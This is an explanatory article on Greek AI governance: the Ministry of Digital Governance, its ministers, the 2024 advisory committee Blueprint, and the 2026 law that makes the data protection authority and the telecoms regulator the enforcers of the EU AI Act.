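# Greece's Ministry of Digital Governance and the national advisory committee on AI

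## The ministry, its ministers and the first Greek AI law, 2019 to 2023

The Greek government runs its policy on artificial intelligence (AI) through the Ministry of Digital Governance, which also builds the state's online services. Dimitris Papastergiou, a former mayor of the city of Trikala, has led the ministry since 27 June 2023. The Special Secretariat for Artificial Intelligence and Data Governance has been its AI unit since July 2025. Outside the ministry, Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis set up a High-Level Advisory Committee on AI in October 2023 to advise him. The MIT computer scientist Constantinos Daskalakis chairs it.

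Most of the rules on AI in Greece now come from the European Union. The EU's AI Act, a regulation of June 2024, applies directly in every member state. The main decision it leaves to national governments is who enforces it. Greece had passed its own AI rules two years earlier, in Law 4961/2022, while Kyriakos Pierrakakis was minister. A new law repealed those rules in July 2026.

### What the ministry controls

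Greece created a separate ministry for electronic government in June 2011. Later governments merged it into the interior ministry in January 2015 and split it off again, in two parts, in November 2016. One part, the Ministry of Digital Policy, Telecommunications and Media, became the Ministry of Digital Governance in July 2019, when Mitsotakis formed his first cabinet. Presidential Decree 40/2020 sets out how the ministry works internally.

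The ministry's remit extends well beyond AI. It has one general secretariat for telecommunications and post and another for the state's information systems, and it oversees the Hellenic Space Agency. The bill that became Law 5321/2026, the Hellenic Parliament's *Μέτρα εφαρμογής του Κανονισμού (ΕΕ) 2024/1689 του Ευρωπαϊκού Κοινοβουλίου και του Συμβουλίου* ("Measures implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/1689"), also lists the National Cybersecurity Authority and the company that runs Pharos, Greece's "AI factory", among the bodies the ministry supervises. "AI factory" is the EU's term for a publicly backed centre where companies and researchers get computing power and technical help. At the end of 2025 the ministry was running 109 digital projects with a total budget of €3.3 billion, according to Protothema's *The digital transformation of 2025 in Greece* (2025). Work then under way included digitising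 more than 1.1 billion pages of archives on justice, health, land and immigration.

Some of the AI is already in daily use. The ministry's chatbot mAigov, which helps citizens find public services, has handled more than 4.4 million queries, according to Digital Watch's *Greece advances digital transformation with AI, interoperability and cybersecurity measures*. The land registry, the Hellenic Cadastre, uses a language model to read property contracts, which has cut assessment times from hours to minutes, according to the law firm Drakopoulos's Greek chapter in Chambers' legal guide *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). A national supercomputer, Daedalus, is part of the same programme. The ministry therefore buys and runs a lot of AI while also writing the rules for it, which is one reason it matters who checks public bodies' systems.

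Official papers differ on the ministry's name. The government added "and Artificial Intelligence" to it in June 2025, but the legal act behind the change is hard to identify. In mid-July 2025 Mitsotakis and Papastergiou signed the decision that created the Special Secretariat, *Σύσταση Ειδικής Γραμματείας Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης και Διακυβέρνησης Δεδομένων στο Υπουργείο Ψηφιακής Διακυβέρνησης* (2025). The decision uses the old name throughout, and its preamble cites the 2020 decree on the ministry's organisation but no act of renaming.

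Both names have been used since then. The new name appears at the top of a conference notice from the ministry, the Ministry of Digital Governance and AI's *AIForum25* (2025). Protothema's *Greece opens public consultation on national framework for regulating AI* (2026), a report on the AI bill of June 2026, also uses the new name, but the bill itself uses the old one. The longer name seems to be a political title that Greek legislative drafters have not adopted, though a decree may exist that they did not cite.

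### Three ministers

Kyriakos Pierrakakis, the first minister, studied computer science in Athens, then public policy at Harvard and technology policy at MIT. From 2015 to 2019 he directed research at diaNEOsis, a Greek think tank. He began his political career in the centre-left party PASOK and moved towards New Democracy, the centre-right party, after Mitsotakis became its leader. In the months before the 2019 election he drew up a programme for the digital transformation of the Greek state. Mitsotakis swore him in as Minister of State and Minister for Digital Governance on 9 July 2019.

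He spent most of his term digitising public services. His ministry built gov.gr, a single website for dealings with the state, then a phone app that holds identity cards and driving licences and another that gives patients their health records. This work matters for AI mainly as groundwork, because a chatbot such as mAigov is of little use until the services behind it are online.

Pierrakakis left the ministry on 26 May 2023, between that year's two general elections. Sokratis Katsikas ran it for a month in Ioannis Sarmas's caretaker cabinet. Papastergiou took over on 27 June, after Mitsotakis won the second election. A graduate of the National Technical University of Athens, Papastergiou had been mayor of Trikala since 2014. Greece has tested driverless buses in the city under a 2021 law on pilot projects for autonomous vehicles.

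Both men were still in government at the start of December 2026. On 1 December Papastergiou spoke as minister at the EU's telecommunications council in Brussels, Ντελέζος reported in the newspaper Ta Nea (*Παπαστεργίου*, 2026). A month earlier he had presented the digital projects the government wants to advance or finish before the next elections, according to iefimerida.gr (*Παπαστεργίου*, 2026).

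Pierrakakis was education minister until March 2025 and has been finance minister since. In December 2025 the eurozone's finance ministers elected him president of the Eurogroup, the body in which they meet, for two and a half years. bankingnews.gr's *Pierrakakis on Bloomberg* (2026) called him both finance minister and Eurogroup president on 1 December 2026, and The Brussels Times' *Greece’s rebound spotlights EU’s economic balancing act, Eurogroup leader says* (2026) covered a speech he gave as Eurogroup president in Luxembourg the same day.

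### Law 4961/2022, duty by duty

Parliament passed Law 4961/2022 in July 2022, while EU governments were still negotiating the AI Act. The law covers "emerging technologies" in general, and one chapter is about AI. That chapter placed duties on public bodies and private companies, but excluded systems for military, defence or national security purposes.

Public bodies had transparency duties and had to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, a study of what a system decides or helps to decide, what data it needs, and whom it could harm. The courts have since gone further on explanation, on more general grounds. In Decision 1206/2024 the Council of State, Greece's highest administrative court, held that an authority must explain an individual decision whether it fully or only partly automated the data processing behind it. According to Chambers, the authority has to set out the key stages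 of the calculation and the variables used, so that the person can tell whether the legal conditions were met and a judge can review the result.

Employers had to tell workers when AI affected recruitment or working conditions. This duty probably reached more people than any other in the chapter, because it applied regardless of how risky the system was. The law also required registers of AI systems, to make it possible to trace which systems were in use and where, and placed some transparency duties on medium-sized and large companies.

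The chapter's remaining provisions concerned the government itself. They created a coordinating committee for AI and an AI observatory to monitor how the country carried out its national AI strategy.

The duties on public bodies and employers were law and needed no new institution, but it is doubtful how much of the rest was ever put into practice. Greek statutes often leave the working detail to later decrees and ministerial decisions. In May 2026 the Drakopoulos lawyers wrote in the Chambers guide that those due under Article 113 "appear to have been halted". They suspected that the government was waiting for the EU to finish amending the AI Act. That can explain a delay in 2025 or 2026, but it hardly explains the three years before.

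The 2026 bill is the best evidence on the observatory, but it is inconsistent about whether one already exists. Article 2 of the Hellenic Parliament's text refers to strengthening the observatory's operation, which implies that it does, yet Article 22 establishes an AI observatory in the ministry. Three of the four tasks in Article 22 repeat, almost word for word, tasks that the Greek government gave to a department of the Special Secretariat in July 2025: collecting data on the strategy, identifying the bodies that carry it out, and writing reports on AI activity in Greece. If an observatory had been at work since 2022, the government would have had little reason to give the same work to a new department and then establish the observatory again a year later.

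The same is largely true of the registers. The bill sets up a single register of the AI systems that public bodies use, and gives bodies that already run such systems until 31 December 2026 to declare them. Individual bodies may have kept their own lists after 2022, but there was clearly no complete central list. The advisers' Blueprint of November 2024 proposed a new interministerial committee to oversee AI policy, which suggests that the first coordinating committee had not been meeting. That committee and the observatory probably had little more than a legal existence.

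Regulators used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, rather than Law 4961/2022 when they acted against AI companies. The Hellenic Data Protection Authority (HDPA), the independent body that enforces privacy law, fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI €20 million in 2022 for unlawfully collecting biometric data. In 2025 it found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had failed to appoint a representative in the EU. In 2026 the Chambers guide still described the GDPR as the main enforcement tool in this field.

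### The AI Act overtakes the Greek law

The AI Act sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. It bans some practices outright, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. Companies may sell and use high-risk systems only under strict duties. A system can be high-risk because of its use, for instance in hiring, policing or asylum cases (listed in Annex III), or because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device or a lift (Annex I). A third tier carries only transparency duties. Chatbot users must know that they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes need a label. Most other systems face few or no specific obligations.

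Each member state must name two kinds of authority. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems that are on sale or in use, deals with infringements and imposes penalties. A notifying authority approves and monitors the "notified bodies", the organisations that assess whether certain high-risk systems meet the requirements. A state may have several of each, but one market surveillance authority must act as the single point of contact for the public and the EU. The deadline for naming the authorities was 2 August 2025, and Greece missed it by almost a year.

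EU law takes precedence over national law, so from 2024 Law 4961/2022 mattered mainly where the AI Act was silent. The Drakopoulos lawyers named two such areas in May 2026: the duty to inform workers about systems below the high-risk threshold, and the registers. Two months later both were gone. Article 26 of the bill repeals the whole AI chapter of the 2022 law, and the entry for the new law in the OECD's *AI initiatives from Greece* likewise describes it as replacing the earlier provisions. (The OECD is the Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy democracies.)

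The new law has a register for the public sector, but none of the bill's articles on AI restores the employers' duty. The AI Act limits the loss, because it treats most software for hiring and managing staff as high-risk and requires employers to tell workers about it. For workplace AI that is not classed as high-risk, however, neither law gives Greek workers the specific right to information they had in 2022.

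### The strategy that did not appear

The observatory of 2022 was supposed to monitor a national AI strategy, which the government had announced while Pierrakakis was minister. There is no sign that the government adopted or published one before he left office. The OECD's later review, *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, has the clearest evidence. Its chapter on Greece describes the Blueprint of November 2024 as "the first phase of establishing a national AI strategy", which implies that no finished strategy came before it. It is unclear whether officials ever completed a draft.

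Greek legal texts nonetheless refer to "the National Strategy for AI" as settled. Under the Greek government's decision of July 2025, for example, one department must design, draft and update the national strategy for data, while the matching department for AI only has to monitor the AI strategy's progress and coordinate the bodies involved. The preamble cites no act that adopted the AI strategy. By 2026 the Drakopoulos lawyers were calling the Blueprint "the national strategy", although it came from the Prime Minister's advisers, not the ministry.

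## The advisory committee's 2024 Blueprint and what became of it

Mitsotakis asked the advisory committee, whose members came from outside the ministry, to outline a national AI strategy. (The OECD dates the committee to November 2023, but the committee reports that its subcommittees were meeting weekly from late October.) The members presented their recommendations to Mitsotakis on 25 November 2024, according to Protothema's *Six flagship projects for Artificial Intelligence in Greece* (2024). Their report, *A Blueprint for Greece's AI Transformation* by Daskalakis, Drakopoulos and colleagues, is about 150 pages long.

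### Who wrote it, and on what evidence

Eleven members wrote the Blueprint, though one, the computer scientist Ioannis Pittas, left in April 2024. Ten of the eleven hold or have held university or research posts. Daskalakis is also chief scientist of Archimedes, an AI unit of the Athena Research Center, and another member, Timos Sellis, directs the unit. Kimon Drakopoulos teaches at the University of Southern California's business school.

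Two members were philosophers: John Tasioulas of Oxford, who works on ethics and law, and Vasso Kindi of the University of Athens, who works on the philosophy of science. The others included a constitutional lawyer, Greece's ambassador to the OECD and the acting head of the national bioethics commission. The only member from business was Andreas Stavropoulos, a partner in the venture capital firm Threshold. Nobody on the list worked for the Ministry of Digital Governance.

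The philosophers' influence is easy to see in "human flourishing", one of the eight principles that the committee wanted to govern the strategy. Under it, the members wrote that AI should not be used to replace human work purely to cut costs, which is an unusual position in a plan for attracting technology companies.

The committee split into four subcommittees covering business, education and research, regulation, and the state's use of AI. Members interviewed more than 20 government officials and more than 30 startup founders and representatives of large companies, and held over 20 meetings with officials from other European governments. They also ran two workshops with large Greek companies.

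The consultancy Accenture Greece gave free technical and operational support. Accenture sells governments help with the kind of project the committee recommended, and the members reviewed Accenture's studies in their research. This is a potential conflict of interest, though nothing shows that it changed a recommendation.

The survey of startups is weak evidence. It covered only 21 companies, all with Greek founders or operations in Greece. They scored seven factors that matter to AI companies, both for Greece and internationally, and every factor scored lower for Greece. Skilled staff scored highest, at 2.5 for Greece and 3.7 internationally, while the other six factors all scored below 2 for Greece. Daskalakis and colleagues did not make clear whether a score measures how important a factor is or how good conditions are, and the two readings would lead to different policies. The finding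 about staff is better supported than the rest because large companies gave the same answer in interviews.

### The six flagship programmes

The committee put its main recommendations into six "flagship programmes". Its outline of them has no deadlines or budgets, so progress is hard to measure. The Ministry of Digital Governance's *Απάντηση επί της υπ’ αρ. 2475-27.5.2026 Ερώτησης* (2026) ("Reply to Question 2475 of 27 May 2026") is a useful official account of what the government has done since. The ministry sent this reply to the opposition MP Frangiskos Parasyris on 5 June 2026 and mentioned neither the Blueprint nor the committee in it. It is unclear whether the committee still meets.

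The **AI ecosystem** programme has produced the most results. The committee reasoned that private companies now build most of the leading models and applications, and that these companies go where researchers, investors, data and computing power are close together. It wanted Greece to bid for one of the EU's AI factories and run it as an accelerator for startups. Members would get subsidised time on Daedalus, access to pooled data and some legal protection for experiments.

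Greece won its bid, and Pharos became one of the EU's first seven AI factories. The OECD puts its funding at €30 million. A 2025 law created a state-owned company to run it. Pharos concentrates on health, Greek language and culture, and sustainability, the fields the committee had suggested. The ministry also wants a second AI factory in northern Greece, for farming and energy. Papastergiou has named Kozani as the site, according to an Ellada24 report from a conference of his party, New Democracy.

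Daedalus took longer, and Mitsotakis attended its inauguration on 19 October 2026 in Lavrion, south-east of Athens, where it occupies a former power station. According to EuroHPC JU (2026), the EU's supercomputing partnership, it ranked 31st in the June 2026 list of the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers and 23rd for energy efficiency. Its measured speed is 85.69 petaflops, about 86 million billion calculations a second. EconoTimes' *Greece Inaugurates Daedalus Supercomputer, Plans December Access* (2026) put the budget at €58.9 million including VAT. The OECD's earlier figure was €42 million, and VAT alone does not explain the difference.

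Users were due to get access gradually from December 2026, so Daedalus can hardly have helped Greek companies yet. How much it helps them will depend largely on the terms of access. The EU usually gives out computing time through separate calls for applications. The committee wanted a more flexible and predictable system, with lower prices for companies with a presence in Greece.

At the Thessaloniki trade fair in September 2025, Papastergiou presented Daedalus and Pharos as the foundation of the country's AI ecosystem, according to *From Innovation to Impact* by GRNET, the state company that runs Greece's research network. The committee can take only limited credit for either. Daedalus dates from 2023, and the Blueprint treats the machine as already on its way. Pharos started in 2024, the year the committee reported, so officials must have been working on the bid before the committee presented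 its advice. The committee may still have helped shape that bid, since the fields match so closely.

The committee proposed a Greek language and culture data space, a shared store of high-quality Greek texts and cultural data, with licensing rules, that developers could use to adapt existing language models or train new ones. Commercial models learn mostly from the internet, where English dominates. The committee found that the best of them, as of 2024, handled Greek much worse than English and drew their knowledge and norms largely from non-Greek sources.

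It is unclear whether the store exists in that form. The ministry and Greek research centres take part in two related EU projects, LLMs4EU and LLM Bridge, that aim to extend open language models to Greek. Those projects deal with the models, but the harder part of the committee's idea is probably the licensing, because the owners of good Greek text have to agree to share it.

Greece trains good computer scientists but loses many of them after their first degree. The committee reported that in 2019, 11% of the European researchers who gave talks on their papers at NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, were of Greek origin. It proposed an "AI Center of Excellence", a graduate school and research centre with a substantial endowment and its own legislation to protect its independence. The centre could partner with a well-known foreign university. It would also retrain workers and advise the government.

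The OECD listed the institute among Greece's initiatives without a start date or budget. The ministry left it out of its reply in June 2026, but this proves little, since a graduate school would be a matter for the education ministry. It is unclear whether anyone has begun to set it up. Archimedes already does some of the institute's intended work, with €21 million from the EU's recovery fund to pay for visiting researchers and doctoral students. In May 2026 its parent body, the Athena Research Center, agreed to work on AI for public administration with the Special Secretariat, according to the center's *Signing of a Memorandum of Understanding* (2026).

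The committee was concerned about uneven access to good teaching material, so it proposed a single national education website. Experts from universities and companies would publish courses there after a quality check and earn money according to how many people used them. The state would subsidise access for students and other groups. The site would also host competitions and vocational training.

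The OECD had no date or budget for this programme either, and its later progress is unclear. Some parts exist separately. The ministry has offered free online courses in digital skills since 2021, and Archimedes helped launch a national AI competition for school pupils in 2024. The Special Secretariat and two other public bodies have since published a free guide, "Artificial Intelligence for Everyone", which volunteers from Greece's leading scientists helped write. The guide is useful but much more limited than a marketplace that pays teachers for courses.

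**A global ethics forum and an observatory for democracy.** The committee justified this programme by arguing that the country of Plato and Aristotle was a natural place to debate the ethics of AI. It cited a paper on AI ethics and Aristotle that Tasioulas had written with Josiah Ober. The forum would produce courses and podcasts, hold a high-level international meeting every year, and track AI's effects on democratic processes around the world.

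It is unclear whether the government has held such a meeting. The committee wanted the observatory to look at elections and public debate in every country, whereas the one in the 2026 law monitors how Greece carries out its own AI strategy.

**Data governance.** The committee thought Greece could not outspend the countries that lead in AI but could offer good public data, which companies need to adapt general models to a field such as shipping or health. It wanted the state to list all its datasets, check their quality, put them into common formats and set clear rules on who may use them. In health, it saw an advantage in being late, because Greece still had many records to digitise and could put them in a form that suits AI from the start.

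The ministry has relaunched its open data site, data.gov.gr. Papastergiou told his party conference that the new site was to host more than 9,000 datasets from 450 public bodies. At an investors' meeting he gave the number as 22,000, according to Euro2day's *Papastergiou* (2026). The site may have grown between the two speeches, or he may have been counting different things. Neither figure measures the quality of the data. In June 2026 the ministry was still working on the common system for classifying and governing data, and on a central hub for analysing large datasets.

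### An officer above the ministries, or a unit inside one

Good data rules are of little use if nobody can make ministries follow them, so in Proposal 5.3 the committee proposed dividing the work between two new bodies.

A Chief AI Strategy Officer would sit in the Presidency of the Government, the office that supports the Prime Minister. The officer would set priorities, coordinate every ministry's AI and data projects, watch their budgets and timetables, settle disputes between departments and step in where necessary. A separate Data and AI Office, "perhaps within the Ministry of Digital Governance", would do the technical work: building the data systems, enforcing the rules on data and putting AI tools into service. (The committee also wanted a national AI supervisory authority, separate from both.)

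In July 2025 the government created the Special Secretariat, which Vassilis Karkatzounis leads and which reports directly to the Minister of Digital Governance. It closely resembles the office the committee envisioned, but it also does some of the officer's work. The ministry describes the Secretariat's mission as designing, coordinating and carrying out policy on AI and data.

An official who answers to Papastergiou has to coordinate ministries run by Papastergiou's equals, while an officer working for the Prime Minister would have had more power to overrule a health or defence minister who did not want to share data. The committee also wanted one body to supervise and another to build. The Special Secretariat does both, so on the ministry's own projects it has to judge its own department's work.

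The government's choice has some merit. The ministry already had the staff, systems and contracts, while an adviser close to the Prime Minister can end up with a senior title but no one to direct. The committee's plan depended on the officer having real authority over budgets, which ministers rarely give up.

It is unclear whether Mitsotakis ever appointed a Chief AI Strategy Officer. Official accounts seem to have stopped mentioning the post early on. The OECD did not include the officer in its list of the main bodies that were to govern AI under the Blueprint, and it named the ministry as the central coordinator. In its June 2026 reply the ministry named only the Special Secretariat when it described how the government organises AI policy.

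### Is the Blueprint Greece's national strategy?

Many people call the Blueprint Greece's national AI strategy. Digital Watch's entry on *A Blueprint for Greece's AI Transformation* (2024) describes it as "Greece's national artificial intelligence (AI) strategy". In February 2025, less than three months after receiving it, Mitsotakis said that Greece was one of the first countries to have developed "a coherent national strategy" for AI, according to Protothema's *Kyriakos Mitsotakis* (2025). He presumably meant the Blueprint.

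*A Blueprint for Greece's AI Transformation* (2024) is better described as advice than as policy. The committee's members wrote of a "proposed national strategy", and the government's web page for the Blueprint presents it as the committee's study and proposals. It is uncertain whether the government formally adopted the Blueprint, or some other text, as policy. The decision that created the Special Secretariat cites no such adoption.

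Greece does not appear to have had an AI strategy before the Blueprint, although Papastergiou has said otherwise. He told the New Democracy conference that the country had had one since 2022 and had since updated it, Ellada24 reported, which would make the Blueprint at most a revision. But in 2022 Greece's Economic and Social Committee, an official advisory body for dialogue between employers, unions and other groups, was still calling on the government to design a strategy, as it recalled in its *Γνώμη της Ο.Κ.Ε.* (2026) ("Opinion of the Economic and Social Committee") on the AI bill. The OECD found that until the Blueprint Greece had run its AI projects under a general plan for digital government from 2020. Papastergiou may have meant Law 4961/2022, which dates from the year he gave but is not a strategy.

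The observatory in the 2026 law needs a document with targets to measure progress against. If that document is the Blueprint, the government can count Pharos as a success and treat the proposal for a Chief AI Strategy Officer as a suggestion it was free to ignore.

### How much AI Greeks use

Parasyris's question of May 2026 was about results, and its title referred to studies that ranked Greece among the last for AI and productivity. The ministry replied that public debate sometimes confuses AI use by individuals, by businesses and by the state. It said that Eurostat's 2025 figures put Greece among the leading EU countries for individuals' familiarity with generative AI, and that adoption by businesses and the state depended largely on the structure of the economy and on public infrastructure. It gave no figures for businesses or for productivity.

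The ministry is right about individuals. In 2025, 44.1% of people in Greece used generative AI, against an EU average of 32.7%, according to *Greece snapshot digital skills* on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform.

On businesses, the evidence supports the MP. The European Commission's *Greece's 2026 Digital Decade Country Report* (2026), part of a yearly review of progress towards the EU's digital targets, found that AI adoption by Greek enterprises "remains low", though it described recent initiatives as an opportunity to raise it. Greek companies are therefore behind in a market that is moving quickly. Nearly 20% of enterprises across the EU use AI, and adoption rose by 48% in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU’s edge in AI clouded by gaps in tech and talent*.

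The ministry's explanation is partly convincing. Small and medium-sized companies have been slow to go digital, as Naftemporiki's *Slow SMEs digitalization emerges as a competitiveness challenge for Greece* reported from the Commission's findings, and Daedalus was not yet running. But the newspaper also identified a skills shortage as a key obstacle, which the ministry did not give as a cause. A supercomputer will do little about that shortage or about resistance to new technology, especially among older employees. Two years earlier, the committee had listed both among the biggest obstacles to large companies' using AI quickly.

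## Naming the authorities that enforce the EU AI Act, 2024 to 2026

The advisory committee's Blueprint proposed creating an independent National AI Supervisory Authority within a year (Proposal 5.1) and keeping Greece at the business-friendly end of EU practice (Proposal 5.4). The government did not create the authority. Law 5321/2026 gives most of the work to the HDPA, the privacy regulator, and a smaller share to the Hellenic Telecommunications and Post Commission (EETT), which regulates phone, internet and postal companies.

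A new authority would probably also have been late. A year after the Blueprint's publication was November 2025, three months past the EU's deadline. The government took 20 months to choose two existing authorities.

The AI Act lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights demand a company's documents on a high-risk AI system, and it required each member state to name these bodies. In November 2024 Greece named four: the Hellenic Data Protection Authority, the Ombudsman, the authority for communications privacy and the National Commission for Human Rights. Being named does not give them the power to impose fines, and they must ask a market surveillance authority if they want a system tested.

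### Why an existing authority

The government gave its reasons in the bill's explanatory report. Parliament's Scientific Service, which reviews bills for MPs, quoted them in its *Έκθεση επί του νομοσχεδίου* (2026) ("Report on the bill"). The constitution guarantees the HDPA's independence, and the HDPA already enforces the GDPR. Since 2024 it has also helped enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The government added that the EU had made its own data protection supervisor responsible for AI. According to the bill's impact assessment, this was the model for Greece. Officials also looked at how Germany, the Netherlands and Spain had organised supervision.

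The EU model is a weak precedent because the European supervisor checks the AI that EU institutions use, while the HDPA has to watch every employer, school and police force in Greece. The AI Act itself provides a better argument, since it requires a data protection authority, or a body with equivalent independence, to supervise high-risk systems in policing, border control and the courts. This made the HDPA the obvious candidate for the most sensitive systems, whichever body supervised the rest, and a new regulator would probably have had to share supervision with it.

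Greece has forgone a regulator that works only on AI. The HDPA's expertise is in personal data, which some high-risk systems hardly use. For example, software that helps run a water or electricity network can be high-risk without processing any personal data.

### From draft to law in 25 days

The ministry put its draft online late on 21 June 2026 and closed the consultation at 9:00 on 6 July. The Economic and Social Committee counted this as 14 days and 9 hours, which it found too short for such a complex subject. By law, the committee has 30 to 45 days to give an opinion. The government can cut that to 15 days in exceptionally urgent cases, but it had not said that this was one. The committee welcomed the bill in principle as a noteworthy effort but had reservations about particular articles.

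The draft then grew from the 42 articles that the Economic and Social Committee had described to the 49 that MPs received. One addition made it a crime to remove labels from deepfakes. The State Accounting Office, which estimates what bills will cost, covered the new offence in its *Έκθεση Γενικού Λογιστηρίου του Κράτους* (2026) ("Report of the State Accounting Office"), signed on the evening of 6 July. Officials had therefore drafted the offence no later than about twelve hours after the consultation closed. The public had no chance to comment on it, although it is the only AI provision that can lead to a prison sentence.

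A parliamentary committee examined the bill in four sittings between 9 and 15 July, with Papastergiou present. According to its report, the committee heard from EETT's vice-president, three HDPA representatives, the human rights commission, the head of the Athena Research Center and an association of technology companies. Four of the twelve speakers came from the land registry, its staff unions and the Rhodes bar association, because the second half of the bill was largely about land registration and other ministry business. The speakers did not include the Ombudsman, the communications privacy authority or Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights organisation.

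New Democracy's rapporteur supported the bill. The Communist Party and Course of Freedom, a smaller opposition party, voted against it in committee. The main opposition's rapporteur and the speakers for Syriza, Greek Solution and Niki reserved their positions for the plenary, which passed the bill on 16 July, iefimerida.gr reported.

The HDPA had given a formal opinion on 7 July. The Scientific Service quoted only one point from it, a complaint that the drafters had used an abbreviation for the authority that the HDPA dropped in 2020. The Scientific Service's own criticisms were more serious, but it signed them on 15 July, the day before the vote, so MPs had little time to act on them.

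### Who supervises what

The parliamentary committee recommended the bill without changes. PwC's *New national framework for the implementation of the AI Act in Greece* (2026) summarises the published law. Its summary matches the tabled bill on the authorities, the sandbox, the public register and its deadline, the deepfake offence and the publication of penalties.

Under Article 3, the HDPA is the market surveillance authority for banned practices, the high-risk uses in Annex III and systems subject to transparency duties. Article 4 makes it Greece's single point of contact. The HDPA must publish a list of the other supervisors, with their fields and email addresses, and deal with the European Commission on Greece's behalf.

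Those other supervisors are the regulators that already check the safety of products such as medical devices and toys, and they remain responsible when a product contains high-risk AI. This is sensible, since a regulator of medical devices knows far more about scanners than the HDPA does. However, the bill identifies them only as whichever authorities Greek law has appointed under a list of EU product rules, and the Scientific Service found it unclear who they were. It warned that a company could get a fine annulled by disputing the authority's legal power to impose it. It also noted that the bill mentions only Section A of the AI Act's list of products. AI in Section B products, which include cars, trains and aircraft, seems to fall to the HDPA by default, and the Service asked the government to say whether it intended this.

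EETT is the notifying authority. An organisation that already certifies products and wants to certify their AI too applies to the notifying authority for its sector, which sends the file to EETT and can approve the application only if EETT's assessment is positive. EETT also hosts a new coordination and expertise centre, which is to train the product regulators, give the HDPA technical help and advise small companies and startups. The centre can hire outside experts, but it can pay each no more per year than the ceiling for small public contracts awarded without a tender. That limit will make it hard to attract people whom AI companies also want.

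If the Labour Inspectorate, the Competition Commission or the Bank of Greece comes across an Annex III system in its work, it must tell the HDPA without delay. The ministry's one role in the European structure is to choose Greece's representatives on the European AI Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the AI Act.

### A complaint about a hospital scanner

Article 7 sets up a single complaints system at the HDPA. For example, a patient might complain there that the AI in a hospital scanner breaks the AI Act. Because a scanner is a medical device, the HDPA forwards the complaint to the product regulator, presumably the National Organisation for Medicines, and tells the patient it has done so.

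The regulator has 30 days from receiving the complaint to decide whether the case is its responsibility. If it refuses, the HDPA takes the case itself. (If the patient had complained directly to a product regulator that turned out to be the wrong one, the HDPA would first pass the complaint to the right one.)

The regulator has until day 60 to assess the complaint, report on its progress and set a timetable for its next steps. If it has not reported by then, the HDPA may take over from day 70 at the earliest, after giving the regulator written notice and ten more days. Only the HDPA can then decide the case and impose a penalty, after hearing the company.

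These limits will stop a regulator from ignoring a complaint, but the article sets no deadline for a final decision. A regulator that reports on day 59 with a two-year timetable would comply. The HDPA's power to step in may not survive a court challenge. The Scientific Service found no basis for a change of supervisor in the wording of Article 85 of the AI Act, the complaints provision that this part of the bill is meant to apply.

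### How friendly to business?

The main benefit for companies is the regulatory sandbox, which EETT hosts and runs jointly with the HDPA. EETT will invite applications, set the selection criteria and the maximum number of places, and charge fees that vary by type of applicant. Pharos and the state's defence innovation centre can also take part.

Authorities cannot fine a company in the regulatory sandbox for breaching the AI Act if it keeps to the agreed plan and follows their guidance in good faith, but the company must still compensate anyone its experiment harms. The Scientific Service expected this protection to attract many applications and suggested giving rejected companies a way to object. It also pointed out that the AI Act requires giving small companies and startups priority and free or cheap access, which limits what EETT can charge them.

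Greece chose the stricter option for tests outside the sandbox. A company needs approval from the market surveillance authority to test a high-risk system in real conditions. The AI Act allows national law to treat 30 days without a reply as approval, but Article 13 of the Hellenic Parliament's text requires express written permission. A slow authority can therefore delay a test indefinitely, which is hard to reconcile with Proposal 5.4.

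### Penalties, including for the state

The HDPA and the product regulators can issue warnings and reprimands and impose the AI Act's fines. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. The higher of the two amounts applies, except for small companies, which face the lower. The authorities can also impose periodic penalties of up to 2% of a company's average daily turnover, which is up to €20,000 each time for a company with annual sales of €365 million.

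An authority may take into account whether a company had trained its staff properly in AI, and whether it admits the breach in a settlement procedure that the HDPA is to design. The authorities must publish each penalty with the offender's name. Anyone they penalise can ask the Council of State to annul the decision. Article 20 extends whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the AI Act.

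The AI Act lets member states decide how far public bodies can be fined, and Greece allows such fines. In principle, the HDPA could fine the ministry over its own chatbot, mAigov. Since the proceeds go to the treasury, a fine would only move money within the state, so officials are likely to worry more about its publication.

The deepfake offence is broader. The AI Act requires companies that build AI systems to put machine-readable marks on artificial content, and it requires users of those systems to disclose deepfakes. Under Article 23 of the Greek bill, anyone who removes a mark or disclosure, or obstructs the marking technology, faces imprisonment and a fine. The drafters put this article in a chapter on public bodies, although it applies to everyone. Its wording does not require intent to deceive, so it seems to cover someone who crops the label off a joke video before sharing it. Prosecutors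 may well ignore such cases, but the consultation would have been a good place to raise them.

### The register of the state's own AI

Before a public body starts to use an AI system, it has to declare it to the register at the Special Secretariat. The declaration must cover:

- the system's purpose, the problem it addresses and the public interest it serves
- the data it uses and the decisions it makes or supports
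- the risks to people's rights, particularly for ethnic, social and age groups and people with disabilities or chronic illnesses
- whether it counts as high-risk, with reasons
- any impact assessments that the law requires.

This is demanding, and it applies to low-risk systems too. The consultation draft gave bodies until 31 October 2026 to declare systems already in use. The final deadline of 31 December is more realistic but still leaves them less than six months.

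The Scientific Service asked whether citizens would be able to see the register, because the bill leaves this unclear. A person refused a benefit can hardly complain about an algorithm without knowing that the agency uses one. The bill lets the AI Observatory use the register for its reports, which it must publish on the Special Secretariat's website. The bill has no similar provision for the HDPA, though the HDPA can request information from any public body under Article 9.

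### Which duties apply now

The EU changed the AI Act while Greek MPs were debating how to enforce it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) dates from 8 July 2026, the day before the Greek parliamentary committee first met on the bill, and took effect on 27 July. It postpones the duties for high-risk systems and simplifies paperwork for smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, an online collection of the official texts.

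The regulation also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to the Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The EU added them to Article 5 of the AI Act, and the Greek law already puts the HDPA in charge of everything in that article, so Greece did not need to legislate again.

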